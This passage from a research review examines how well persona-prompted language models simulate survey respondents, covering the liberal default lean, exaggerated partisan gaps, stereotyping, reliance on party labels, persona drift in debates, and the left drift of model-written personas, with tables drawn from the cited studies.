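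There is little direct evidence on how tuning affects partisan gaps. Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 70B with its base model on the ten ANES questions. On the nine seven-point scales, the average gap was already too wide in the base model, at 1.6 points, and was 2.15 in the tuned one. The two versions gave the same answer in 40% of cases. On health insurance, the base model had the wider gap, at 6 points against 4, and on urban unrest it placed the Democratic Party to the right of the Republican Party. Results from a single pair of old models with such erratic answers cannot establish that tuning causes the exaggeration. Bang and colleagues measured gaps only in tuned models, so their results do not show what tuning contributed.

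### Whether a model can be polarised

In political science, polarisation describes populations. It can mean that people's opinions cluster at opposite ends of a scale, that the parties' supporters move apart on the issues, or that these supporters come to dislike each other. A language model is not a population, and the word is misleading for two of the three findings.

A collapsed answer is close to the opposite of polarisation. If the probabilities represent a public, 99% on one option means near-total agreement, whereas a polarised country would have about half its people at each end. Offsetting extremes belong to a single respondent, and among people they usually indicate weak partisanship. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, members of Congress had a median variance of 0.37, less than half that of the median voter, because legislators mostly take their party's side on every issue.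 Congress would be less polarised if its members answered like Mistral Nemo.

The word "polarised" does fit a silicon sample, because the sample is meant to represent a population and its parties can stand too far apart. The polarisation is then a property of the whole simulation, including the researcher's choice of personas. A sample without independents will look more divided than one that includes them, even if the same model answers for both.

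## How far role-play moves the answers

Simulated Democrats and Republicans give widely different answers in silicon samples, which is evidence that role-play has an effect. But a pollster also needs the persona's answers to resemble those of the real group. The tests so far agree fairly well that a persona prompt can move a capable model's answers a very long way, often to the group's side of an issue, but that the answers are seldom split in the same proportions as the real group's.

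### The case for role-play

The argument comes from Argyle and colleagues and can be set out as three premises:

1. A language model has learned from its training text how many different kinds of people write, and not only an average of them.
2. A persona prompt selects one of these kinds, so the model answers as that kind of person would.
3. Answers under many personas, mixed in the proportions in which such people occur, therefore reproduce the public's answers.

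For the first premise, Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3's bias is "both fine-grained and demographically correlated". On this view, the model has learned which attitudes go with which backgrounds, and a suitable backstory brings out the matching ones. This contradicts the common view that a model has one bias that affects everything it writes. The second premise could fail even if the first is true, because a model may have learned how groups differ without the prompt bringing those differences out. The third follows arithmetically from the other two.

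For their main test, Argyle and colleagues wrote backstories for participants in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each backstory gave the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and a few other details, and stopped just before naming the presidential candidate the person had voted for. The team then recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates.

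| Election | Respondents who voted Republican | GPT-3's estimate | Correlation between real and simulated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

The estimates were off by one to six percentage points, twice in the Democrat's favour and once in the Republican's. GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so the model could not have memorised that result. The correlations were high in most subgroups too, but weak among pure independents, who lean towards neither party.

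The team also tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the relationships between people's answers. They gave it all but one of a person's answers to a set of questions from the 2016 survey and had it supply the missing one. They then measured the association between each pair of answers using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one answer determines the other). The simulated and human values differed by an average of only 0.026, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average.

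These results are good, but they come from a base model, and nearly all pollsters now use tuned ones. The voting test is also easier than it looks, because the backstory includes the person's party. A rule that everyone votes for their own party would also do well, but it couldn't predict the votes of pure independents, the group on which GPT-3 did worst.

### Two kinds of success

Suppose 35% of Republicans support a policy and a model with no persona supports it 90% of the time. A Republican persona that lowers this to 60% moves the answers in the right direction, but most of them still support the policy, while most Republicans don't. A persona that lowers it to 2% matches the majority of Republicans but leaves out nearly all of those who support the policy. Only a persona that ends up near 35% is useful for estimating what Republicans think.

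Role-play can therefore succeed in two ways. The persona's most likely answer can be the one most of the group give, or the persona's answers can match the group's distribution, so that each answer gets about the share it has among real people. The first is enough for a novelist who wants a plausible conservative character, but a pollster needs the second, and a high score on the first is weak evidence of it.

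The voting test by Argyle and colleagues is mostly evidence of the first kind of success. Their correlations count each simulated person as a voter for whichever candidate GPT-3 gave the higher probability, so probabilities of 51% and 99% count the same. The vote totals and the associations between answers are evidence of the second kind, but only for the sample as a whole. A total can be nearly right while the estimates for both parties are badly wrong, as in the previous section's example of 98% and 4% support.

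### Personas in base and tuned models

Argyle and several of her co-authors later tested how much the result depends on using a base model. Their paper, *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner et al., 2025), compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. A typical prompt introduced a Republican who dislikes Democrats, then began a sentence about that person's opinion of Democrats for the model to complete. The team tested each of the 12 versions on 450 combinations of identity and attitude, which covered party, race, religion, gender, sexuality and, as a control, favourite colour. GPT-4o classified the completions.

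This test is very easy, because the prompt states the attitude the model has to express. The base models expressed it nearly 80% of the time. The tuned models did so about 20 percentage points less often, even though their prompt also told them not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant. The difference was largest when the persona disliked the other group. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models' completions were negative, compared with 9% of the tuned models'.

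Tuning evidently weakened the second premise in these models. The open reward models' weak response to persona prompts is consistent with this, since training on such rewards does little to keep a model in character. But the result may not carry over to surveys, because a model that has to choose a letter from A to D cannot refuse, moralise or step out of its role as it can when writing freely. In the free writing, nearly a quarter of the tuned models' completions still contained remarks from an AI assistant. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither base nor tuned models are always better for silicon samples, partly because base models follow complex instructions poorly.

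### OpinionQA's steering test

The best-known evidence against role-play comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who tested steerability on 500 contentious questions. Persona prompts moved most of the nine models closer to the opinions of the 22 groups, though ada, the smallest base model, was an exception. But no disparity between groups disappeared in any model. In most cases, a model's match with all groups improved by a similar amount, so the groups it matched worst by default stayed at the bottom.

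The paper's appendix gives the scores for each party. The table shows four of the models, and the gap is the Democratic score minus the Republican score.

| Model | Republicans, default | Democrats, default | Gap | Republicans, persona | Democrats, persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.769 | 0.781 | 0.012 | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.742 | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.005 |
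| text-davinci-003 | 0.679 | 0.718 | 0.039 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.019 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.034 |

No disparity disappeared, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. For text-davinci-003, the model with the strongest collapse, the Republican score rose by 0.069 and the Democratic score by 0.049, which halved the gap. The gap almost closed for text-davinci-002 and widened for AI21's tuned model.

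The rise is hard to interpret because the default scores cover all 1,498 questions, while the persona scores cover only the 500 contentious ones. The paper compares both on the same 500 questions only in a chart. Using the best of the three persona prompts on each question also raises the persona scores, even if the personas have no effect. The table is therefore better evidence about the gap between the parties than about how much role-play helped either one.

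A persona that always gives its group's most common answer can still fall well short of a perfect score on this measure. Suppose a group splits 50/30/15/5 over four ordered options and the persona always gives the first. The gaps between the running totals are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to a distance of 0.75, so the score is 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.75. The Republican persona of text-davinci-003 scored almost exactly that, which is compatible with a persona that gave the most common Republican answer every time and left out Republicans who disagreed.

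The remaining gap of 0.019 may not reflect a liberal lean either, because near-certain answers match more closely with whichever party is more united. OpinionQA's steering test therefore shows that role-play failed to make nine now-obsolete models match the distributions of survey answers, but not that a Republican persona still answered like a Democrat.

### Personas with and without a political label

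Personas that do not mention politics test something different, because the model has to infer the person's views. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) used 200,000 short descriptions of people from PersonaHub, a collection generated by a language model. Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters took the Political Compass Test as each of these people. The test places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to +10.

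In all four models, most personas landed in the left-libertarian quadrant and clustered tightly, at an average distance of 1.2 to 1.8 points from the cluster's centre. The default lean seems to persist when a persona's description doesn't mention politics. But PersonaHub was not designed to represent a population, and the study has no human results for comparison, so real people who fit these descriptions could in principle score the same way. The tight clustering is more suspicious than the cluster's position, because the descriptions cover so many different people.

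Bernardelle and colleagues then added the words "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every description. The table gives the average shift in points, where positive numbers are shifts toward the right or toward authoritarian positions.

| Model | "Right authoritarian", economic | "Right authoritarian", social | "Left libertarian", economic | "Left libertarian", social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
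| Mistral 7B | +1.18 | +2.26 | −2.18 | −1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 | +3.20 | +0.16 | +0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.29 | +2.44 | −0.15 | +0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 | +1.13 | −1.99 | −1.27 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model's answers in the intended direction. The left-libertarian label had less effect overall, which Bernardelle and colleagues suggest may be because the personas already leaned left. That explanation fits only half of the table. Zephyr moved further with the left-libertarian label than with the right-authoritarian one on both axes, and Mistral did so on the economic axis. A left-leaning start also cannot explain why the left-libertarian label moved the social scores of Llama and Qwen slightly towards authoritarian positions.

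### Liberals and conservatives on moral questions

The PersonaHub study cannot show whether a persona moved the answers too far, because it has no answers from real people to compare them with. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) uses human answers to a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about each kind on a six-point scale. The human data, published in 2009, came from 2,212 volunteers, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative.

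Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the statements in three conditions. In the first, they had no role. In the second, they had to answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology. In the third, they played 28 people, 14 for each side, with short biographies that the researchers built from traits Pew had found to be more common on that side. One of these people was a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a struggling hardware store in a small town in Iowa.

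When the role was simply "liberal", the models came within 0.3 points of real liberals on all five foundations, but in the "conservative" role they were off from real conservatives by 0.4 to 0.8 points on every one. The table shows how far apart the two sides stood, calculated from the differences that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report. A positive number means that conservatives agreed more than liberals did.

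| Foundation | Real people | Named ideology | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.50 | +2.57 |
| Loyalty | +0.29 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Harm | −0.55 | +0.03 | −0.28 |

On the three foundations that conservatives stress more, role-played conservatives and liberals differed in the right direction but by too much. With biographies, the difference on authority was 3.3 times the real one. Most of the excess came from the conservative personas, who scored 1.38 points above real conservatives on authority, while the liberal personas scored 0.54 below real liberals. On fairness and harm, which liberals stress more, role-play shrank or erased the real difference, so its apparent effect depends on which foundation is measured.

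Part of the overshoot may be legitimate. The biographies describe people with many typically conservative traits, and such people may well respect authority more than the average conservative in a sample of volunteers with a median age of 32. The human answers are also old, and the researchers pooled four models that differed from one another. Still, an excess of 1.38 points on a six-point scale seems too large to attribute to the choice of biographies alone, and the personas with only a named ideology exaggerated the same three differences.

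The models' answers without a role were close to their answers in the conservative role, with a significant difference only on fairness, which appears to contradict the liberal lean found in other tests. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the models' default reasoning resembles the models' conception of conservative ideology. A simpler reading is that the models agreed with almost everything. Their default scores were higher than those of both human groups on all five foundations, and a general tendency to agree raises the scores for authority and purity along with the rest. The conservative role would then have changed little because the scores that make someone look conservative on this test were already high.

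### Large swings and a centrist on the left

Debevc and colleagues reported the widest movements in a study published in September 2026. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models five political roles on the Political Compass Test, one for each quarter of the compass and one for the centre. As in their test of the default lean, they averaged the results over many languages and wordings. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a role, +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist, so the two roles spanned most of the scale.

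In both families, larger models separated the roles more clearly. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gave answers that pointed in the role's direction 50% of the time in every role, the rate expected by chance. The larger models' answers also moved further when the prompt explained the role's principles in several sentences instead of using a short label, but the longer prompt made no difference to the small models.

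Debevc and colleagues also looked at the individual statements behind the averages. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four Gemma models. An answer counts as strong if it is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". For the model without a role and for the centrist role, the direction is measured towards the libertarian left.

| Role | Strong answers, economic | Strong answers, social | In the role's direction, economic | In the role's direction, social |
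|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 57% | 71% | 70% |
| Centrist | 21% | 26% | 64% | 71% |
| Libertarian left | 82% | 85% | 84% | 94% |
| Libertarian right | 86% | 79% | 85% | 70% |
| Authoritarian left | 94% | 87% | 89% | 53% |
| Authoritarian right | 87% | 89% | 77% | 81% |

The centrist persona is the clearest example of the default lean persisting under role-play. Playing a centrist made the model's answers much milder but hardly changed which side they were on. Where the model had strongly agreed with a left-leaning statement, it now just agreed. A pollster who simulated moderates this way would get respondents who hold the model's default opinions less firmly, whereas real moderates often hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions.

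Role-play also partly fails for the authoritarian left, but in a different way. The seven models above the smallest followed this role 74% of the time on average on economic statements, but only 48% of the time on social statements, slightly below chance. In one answer, Gemma 3 27B in this role rejected retribution as a principle of justice and argued for reforming offenders and tackling the conditions that lead people to crime. The study can't show whether that is an error, because it has no data on what real people with these politics think.

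For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the other roles moved the answers too far. Personas that answer "strongly" to between 79% and 94% of the statements look more like activists than ordinary party supporters. But the prompts asked for ideologies that few people hold in pure form, and those who do may be that emphatic.

### Which claim of failure holds up

Role-play can move capable current tuned models off their liberal default. Gemma 3 12B crossed most of the political compass, and a single sentence naming the asker's party put leading models from several developers on the Republican side of most questions. Role-play still cannot move very small models off that default, and tuned models from 2024 often failed to express an attitude that the prompt stated outright.

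A more limited claim is that the model's default lean affects its answers wherever the persona leaves its politics open. The PersonaHub cluster and the left-leaning centrist both support this. It matters because many silicon samples need such personas, including independents, moderates and people described only by age and occupation. The evidence is thinner than for party labels, because neither study compared its personas with real people and both used open models well behind the best of late 2026.

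The best-supported claim is that role-play does not reproduce how a group's answers divide. Every test that compared tuned models with human data supports this, from OpinionQA, whose models are now obsolete, to the moral foundations study. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model with a suitable test, more than doubled the partisan gap in Bang, Kim and Min's 14-question survey.

Stronger or more detailed personas do not reliably make the answers more accurate. In the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested, longer descriptions pushed the answers further towards the extremes. In the moral foundations study, biographies moved the difference between the two sides closer to the real one on fairness and harm, but further from it on authority, purity and loyalty. A pollster who adds detail to a persona because its answers seem too mild on one question may therefore make them too extreme on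 another, and cannot tell whether this has happened without answers from the real group.

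## Why role-play falls short

A model asked to answer as a centrist still gives most of its usual left-leaning answers, and its simulated Democrats and Republicans often disagree more than real ones do. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most account for only one of these errors. The tuning formula shows how the same kind of training could produce either error.

### One formula, two opposite errors

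Suppose 20% of real Republicans and 80% of real Democrats give the liberal answer to a question, and a model matches both splits exactly before tuning. As in the earlier example, let the reward margin be one point and β be 0.2, so tuning multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 148.

| | Republicans giving the liberal answer | Democrats giving the liberal answer | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
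| Real people, and the model before tuning | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| After tuning, if the liberal answer always scores higher | 97.4% | 99.8% | 2 points |
| After tuning, if each party's usual answer scores higher | 0.2% | 99.8% | almost 100 points |

If the reward model ignores the persona, the simulated Republican's odds of giving the liberal answer rise from 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to about 37 (about 97%). If the reward flips with the persona, the odds fall to about 0.0017 (about 0.2%). The first result is well above the true 20%, and the second is well below it. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on a real model.

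A reward model that fully accounts for the persona therefore doesn't solve the problem. It still scores one answer at a time, and the more typical answer wins nearly every time. To keep the simulated Republicans within five percentage points of 20%, the two answers' reward scores could differ by at most about 0.06 in either direction. Raters would have to be almost indifferent, preferring one answer in about 51% of comparisons.

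### The default view persists under the role

If a persona shifts the model's default answer without replacing it, simulated Republicans should answer too liberally and simulated Democrats should be roughly right. Weakening the role should also move the model's answers towards those it gives without one.

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) looked for this drift in debates between simulated partisans. They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including each person's position on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant, the default agent, received only the instruction "You are an American". After each round, every agent rated the problem's seriousness from 0 to 10. The ratings were left out of the conversation, so no agent could see them.

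In the main results, from GPT-3.5, the default agent was on the Democratic side on every topic except illegal immigration. It stayed there while the Republican moved a long way towards it, mostly in the first round. On illegal immigration, where the default agent favoured neither side, the two partisans moved towards the middle. Partisans drifted in the same way when the default agent was not in the debate, even when a Republican talked only to another Republican. People, by contrast, tend to become more polarised when they talk with like-minded people, as Labour and Conservative supporters in England did in an experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

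The team also changed the default while keeping the personas' life stories the same. They trained Mistral 7B on a simulated partisan's answers to 100 political questions. After training on Republican answers, all three agents' ratings moved in the Republican direction. This is the closest there is to causal evidence for a persistent default, but it is not conclusive, because training on Republican text may also have directly changed how the model plays a Democrat.

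A debate can weaken a role in other ways too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instruction carries less weight as the conversation grows. An agent may also give way to the other speaker, but that can't easily explain why two Republican agents both became more moderate. A fading instruction can explain this, and it is compatible with drift toward the model's default views, since the model would probably revert to them as the role weakened.

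Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran similar debates with five other models. They had a separate model score each statement instead of relying on the agents' own ratings. Republican agents generally moved towards the centre, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed close to where they had started. On gun control, however, a Republican played by Llama 3.2 first became more agreeable and then hardened its opposition. Two Republicans who debated illegal immigration with a neutral agent also reinforced each other's views, much as people do. This would not happen if the models' default views pulled equally on every role. Most of the debating models were small, as was the scoring model, so differences between topics are hard to interpret.

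The most recent test, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), gave ten agents one-sentence personas for or against electric car subsidies and surveyed them in each of 20 rounds, in runs with and without discussion. Without discussion, every agent with a firmly committed persona stayed on its assigned side, in all five models tested this way. With discussion, agents played by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash remained in two camps, but the camps converged for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents left their assigned side.

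In these models, the default does not by itself weaken a firmly stated opinion. Less committed personas were less stable. In a panel with mixed starting positions, the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5 agents' opinions, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without any discussion, while for GPT-4.1 it rose to 0.60. A falling spread does not show that the agents moved towards a liberal default, because agents can converge on any position.

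*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) similarly reports that simulated changes of mind showed no significant difference from human ones only when the agents began with realistic opinions. Pollsters can write a person's party and age into a persona, but they want the model to supply the opinion, which is where the model's default has the most influence.

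However, a persistent default cannot explain the exaggerated partisan gaps, because it would make simulated Republicans too liberal and therefore too close to Democrats. It also fits poorly with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that one sentence from a conservative asker moved leading models to the Republican side of most questions.

### The model plays a stereotype

The model may drop its default answers but play a typical member of the group rather than a specific one. If so, its personas should predict a person's answers well when that person's opinions are typical of the group and badly when they aren't.

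Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested language models with personas that combined a group and an opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. They call a persona incongruous if, in Pew's surveys, people in the group are less likely than others to hold the opinion. Such people are common. In the paper's analysis, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

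Seven tuned models were asked to write statements that each persona would agree with, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one. Its judgements closely matched those of human raters. The table gives the average share of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

| Subject of the opinion | No group named | Group fits the opinion | Group conflicts with the opinion |
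|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Across the three subjects, the models were 9.7 percentage points less successful with incongruous personas, and the difference was largest in politics. Naming a group that conflicted with the opinion made the models considerably less successful, whereas naming one that fitted it hardly helped. Because the prompt had stated the opinion outright, the group label partly overrode an explicit instruction in these cases. Still, three quarters of the political statements from incongruous personas expressed the stated opinion, and all seven models are now old.

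The same experiment provides evidence against a persistent default. Each model also answered the survey questions without a persona. If the default persisted under a persona, a model should be easier to steer towards opinions it had already expressed. This was true in only 51.5% of cases, barely better than chance. But a default can have little effect when the prompt states the opinion, so the result applies less to personas whose prompts don't state it.

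Preference tuning made the models easier to steer but less varied. Models with only supervised fine-tuning expressed the right opinion 81.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% after direct preference optimisation and 90.3% for models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The last group gained most on opinions typical of liberals and women. Liu, Diab and Fried measured variety as the average difference in meaning between two statements from the same persona. Among the smaller versions of Tulu 2, a family of open models, this difference was 0.52 with supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.43 after direct preference optimisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the easiest model to steer and the least varied, at 0.19.

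These results come from a different comparison than those of Lyman and colleagues, which they seem to contradict. Lyman and colleagues found that tuned models expressed a stated attitude less often than base models did. Liu, Diab and Fried tested no base models, so their figures show only what further tuning adds to a model that already follows instructions. The tuning formula also predicts more obedient personas with less to say when the reward reverses with the persona.

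Recent evidence shows that simulated people closely follow the typical answer. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the traits of one participant in the European Social Survey. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as these personas, then compared the answers with those of the real participants.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
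|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the estimated average answer of people with the same traits | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's own answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance explained by the persona's traits, where 1 is the total variance of people's answers | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The simulated answers were closer to the average for people with the same traits than real people's answers were, but they contained little information about the particular person. The traits explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the simulated answers as in real people's answers. Asking the model again restored little of the missing variety, because the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% of the variation that the traits leave unexplained among people.

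Giving everyone in a group roughly the group's average answer is mild stereotyping, and that alone would leave the distance between groups about right. The exaggerated partisan gaps require a stronger form, in which the model's estimate of the average Republican's answer is too extreme. The representativeness heuristic, which Jeoung and colleagues tested, is one possible cause.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suggest another reason role-play falls short. People seldom state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "the Asian person" is more likely to appear in text about a group than in text by its members. A model given a persona prompt that names the group may therefore draw on what outsiders write about it. To test this, they compared GPT-4's answers with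 what members of a group wrote and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them. In many cases, GPT-4's answers were closer to the imitations.

They expect the problem to be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, rarely remark on being white. The explanation may be weaker for political parties, because partisans often name their own party. However, outsiders' impressions could also affect simulated partisans in another way, since Bisbee and colleagues suggest that models reproduce people's exaggerated beliefs about partisans. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes consistent findings from research on risky decisions, where models' choices resembled what people expect others to do more than what people actually do.

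### The party label outweighs the other traits

A persona usually lists several traits, and the model may give one of them far too much weight. If that trait is party, simulated Republicans should give similar answers regardless of age, race or income. The largest errors should occur for people whose other traits predict different answers than their party does.

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, an unfinished working paper, tested a wide range of models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. They fitted the same regressions to the real and simulated answers to compare how strongly each trait predicted them. The models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used the other traits accurately. This is consistent with Bang, Kim and Min's finding that models give party too much weight.

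The results for Black Republicans partly fit the explanation. For Republicans as a whole, the majority answer from GPT-3.5's personas matched the real majority on 80% of the questions. For Black Republicans it matched on only 50%, as one would expect if the model gave them the standard Republican answers. But the median error in the level of support was about the same for both groups, at 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for all Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its figures for them are imprecise.

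In every model for which the paper compares the parties, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. For GPT-5 mini it was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and for Grok 4.1 Fast it was 30 and 12. A liberal default would explain this difference, and so would a more exaggerated stereotype of Republicans, but we cannot tell which is responsible from the size of the errors alone. Giving party too much weight does not explain the difference, because it should affect both parties.

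Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of the facts in a persona matters. They gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents, in the same wording but in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of support were more than ten points apart. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

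These ranges describe the two most extreme of 100 orders. The standard deviations were between one and four points, so most orders gave fairly similar results, and some of the variation may come from asking the model again. Still, the weight of each trait evidently depends in part on its position in the prompt, which is a problem for any pollster who writes the facts in a single order. This also fits poorly with the idea that party decides everything, because a model that used only party would give the same answer wherever party appeared.

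The European study by Suchecki and Florès suggests that party is one example of a broader pattern, in which the trait closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate the answer. Personal values, such as the importance of tradition, accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third of people's. When the researchers withheld the leading trait, the second-ranked one dominated instead on 13 of the 15 questions. Removing party from a persona would therefore probably not make the model use the remaining traits in a balanced way. It may just rely on the next best clue, such as religion or home state.

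Adding more traits doesn't reliably help either. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two open models personas with several traits, based on American participants in the World Values Survey. Across more than 70,000 answers, the personas didn't clearly improve the overall match with the participants' answers and often made it worse. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply for a few questions and some under-represented groups.

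Some reliance on party is correct because party is among the best predictors of how people vote. But role-played answers rely on it just as confidently for questions on which real supporters of the same party disagree, and this is the error.

### The persona rejects the other side

A model may also play a partisan mainly as an opponent of the other party. A simulated Democrat would then reject conservative positions more strongly than the default model does, but support liberal ones about as much. This would widen the partisan gap even if neither persona exaggerated its own side's beliefs.

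The main evidence comes from *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024). They gave GPT-3.5 six liberal and six conservative statements, 100 times each, first without a persona and then with a Democratic or Republican one. The table shows average agreement on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| Persona | Liberal statements | Conservative statements |
|---|---|---|
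| None | 2.15 | −1.52 |
| Democrat | 1.94 | −2.29 |
| Republican | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The Democratic persona behaved as the explanation predicts. Its agreement with liberal statements did not rise, and its rejection of conservative ones grew by 0.77 points. The evidence from the Republican persona is much weaker, because it moved almost as far towards its own side as away from the other. Its agreement with liberal statements fell by 1.79 points, and its agreement with conservative ones rose by 1.71.

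The Republican persona is better evidence that the model's default persists. It agreed slightly more with liberal statements than with conservative ones, so the role mostly cancelled the model's lean but did not make its answers recognisably Republican. The prompt may be part of the reason. It described a Republican who wants fewer government services, but the statements came from the social part of the Political Compass Test, so the model had to fill in the persona's social views.

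Dong and colleagues found a larger imbalance when they tested cultural values in six languages. In English, for instance, they told the models to play someone who values individualism. On average across the languages, GPT-3.5's agreement with the opposing values fell 3.45 times as far as its agreement with the persona's own values rose. The ratio was 5.18 for Google's Gemini and 1.84 for Llama 2.

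Much of this imbalance could be a ceiling effect. In English, GPT-3.5 started at 7.00 for individualism and 7.37 for collectivism, on a scale from 1 to 9. Agreement with individualism rose by 1.49 out of a possible 2 points (75%), while agreement with collectivism fell by 3.96 out of a possible 6.37 (62%). As a share of the possible change, the model moved further towards the persona's own values than away from the opposing ones. A ceiling cannot fully explain the Democratic result, since agreement with liberal statements still had room to rise and did not.

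The moral foundations study from the previous section provides evidence against the idea that simulated conservatives mainly reject liberal values. If they did, the differences between simulated liberals and conservatives on fairness and harm should have been too large, but role-play made them too small.

Experiments with groups of agents give mixed results. Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, found that belief congruence, the tendency to prefer people who share one's beliefs, was stronger in models than in people. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested newer models and found that the tendency varied between them. When agents could choose whom to listen to, those played by GPT-4.1 strongly favoured peers who agreed with them, while those played by GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such preference. Labelling the agents as members of opposing groups made GPT-4.1's agents more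 divided, but the opinions of the other models' agents stayed about as far apart or converged. Hostility to an opposing group is therefore not a general feature of role-play, although it may contribute to the exaggerated gaps in some models.

### Personas written by models carry the lean themselves

The explanations so far concern how a model answers once it has a persona. But researchers often have a model write the personas too, because detailed information about real people is expensive and raises privacy problems. If the model writes too many liberal personas, the simulated public will lean left even if every persona is played perfectly.

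In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying how much of each persona a model wrote. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from US census data. In the second version, a model added facts such as income and occupation. The third included subjective details such as political views and hobbies, and in the fourth the model wrote a free-form description of the person. They produced about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

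Personas with only census data produced forecasts closest to the real election results. The more text the model added to the personas, the further left the forecasts moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the 2024 forecast based on free descriptions. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the results of those elections were presumably in the training data. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted.

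When a model writes the personas for a silicon sample, it undoes part of the correction the sample is meant to make. Census data supply the correct mix of ages and states, but the model then adds each persona's party, values and life story. This reintroduces the model's own mix of the traits that matter most for a vote.

An automated analysis found that the descriptions also became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship or other negative experiences. Li and colleagues suggest that this emotional, optimistic tone helps push the answers to the left. On questions outside politics, the more elaborate personas were more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The team had no human answers to these questions, so it could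 not tell which version of the personas was more accurate.

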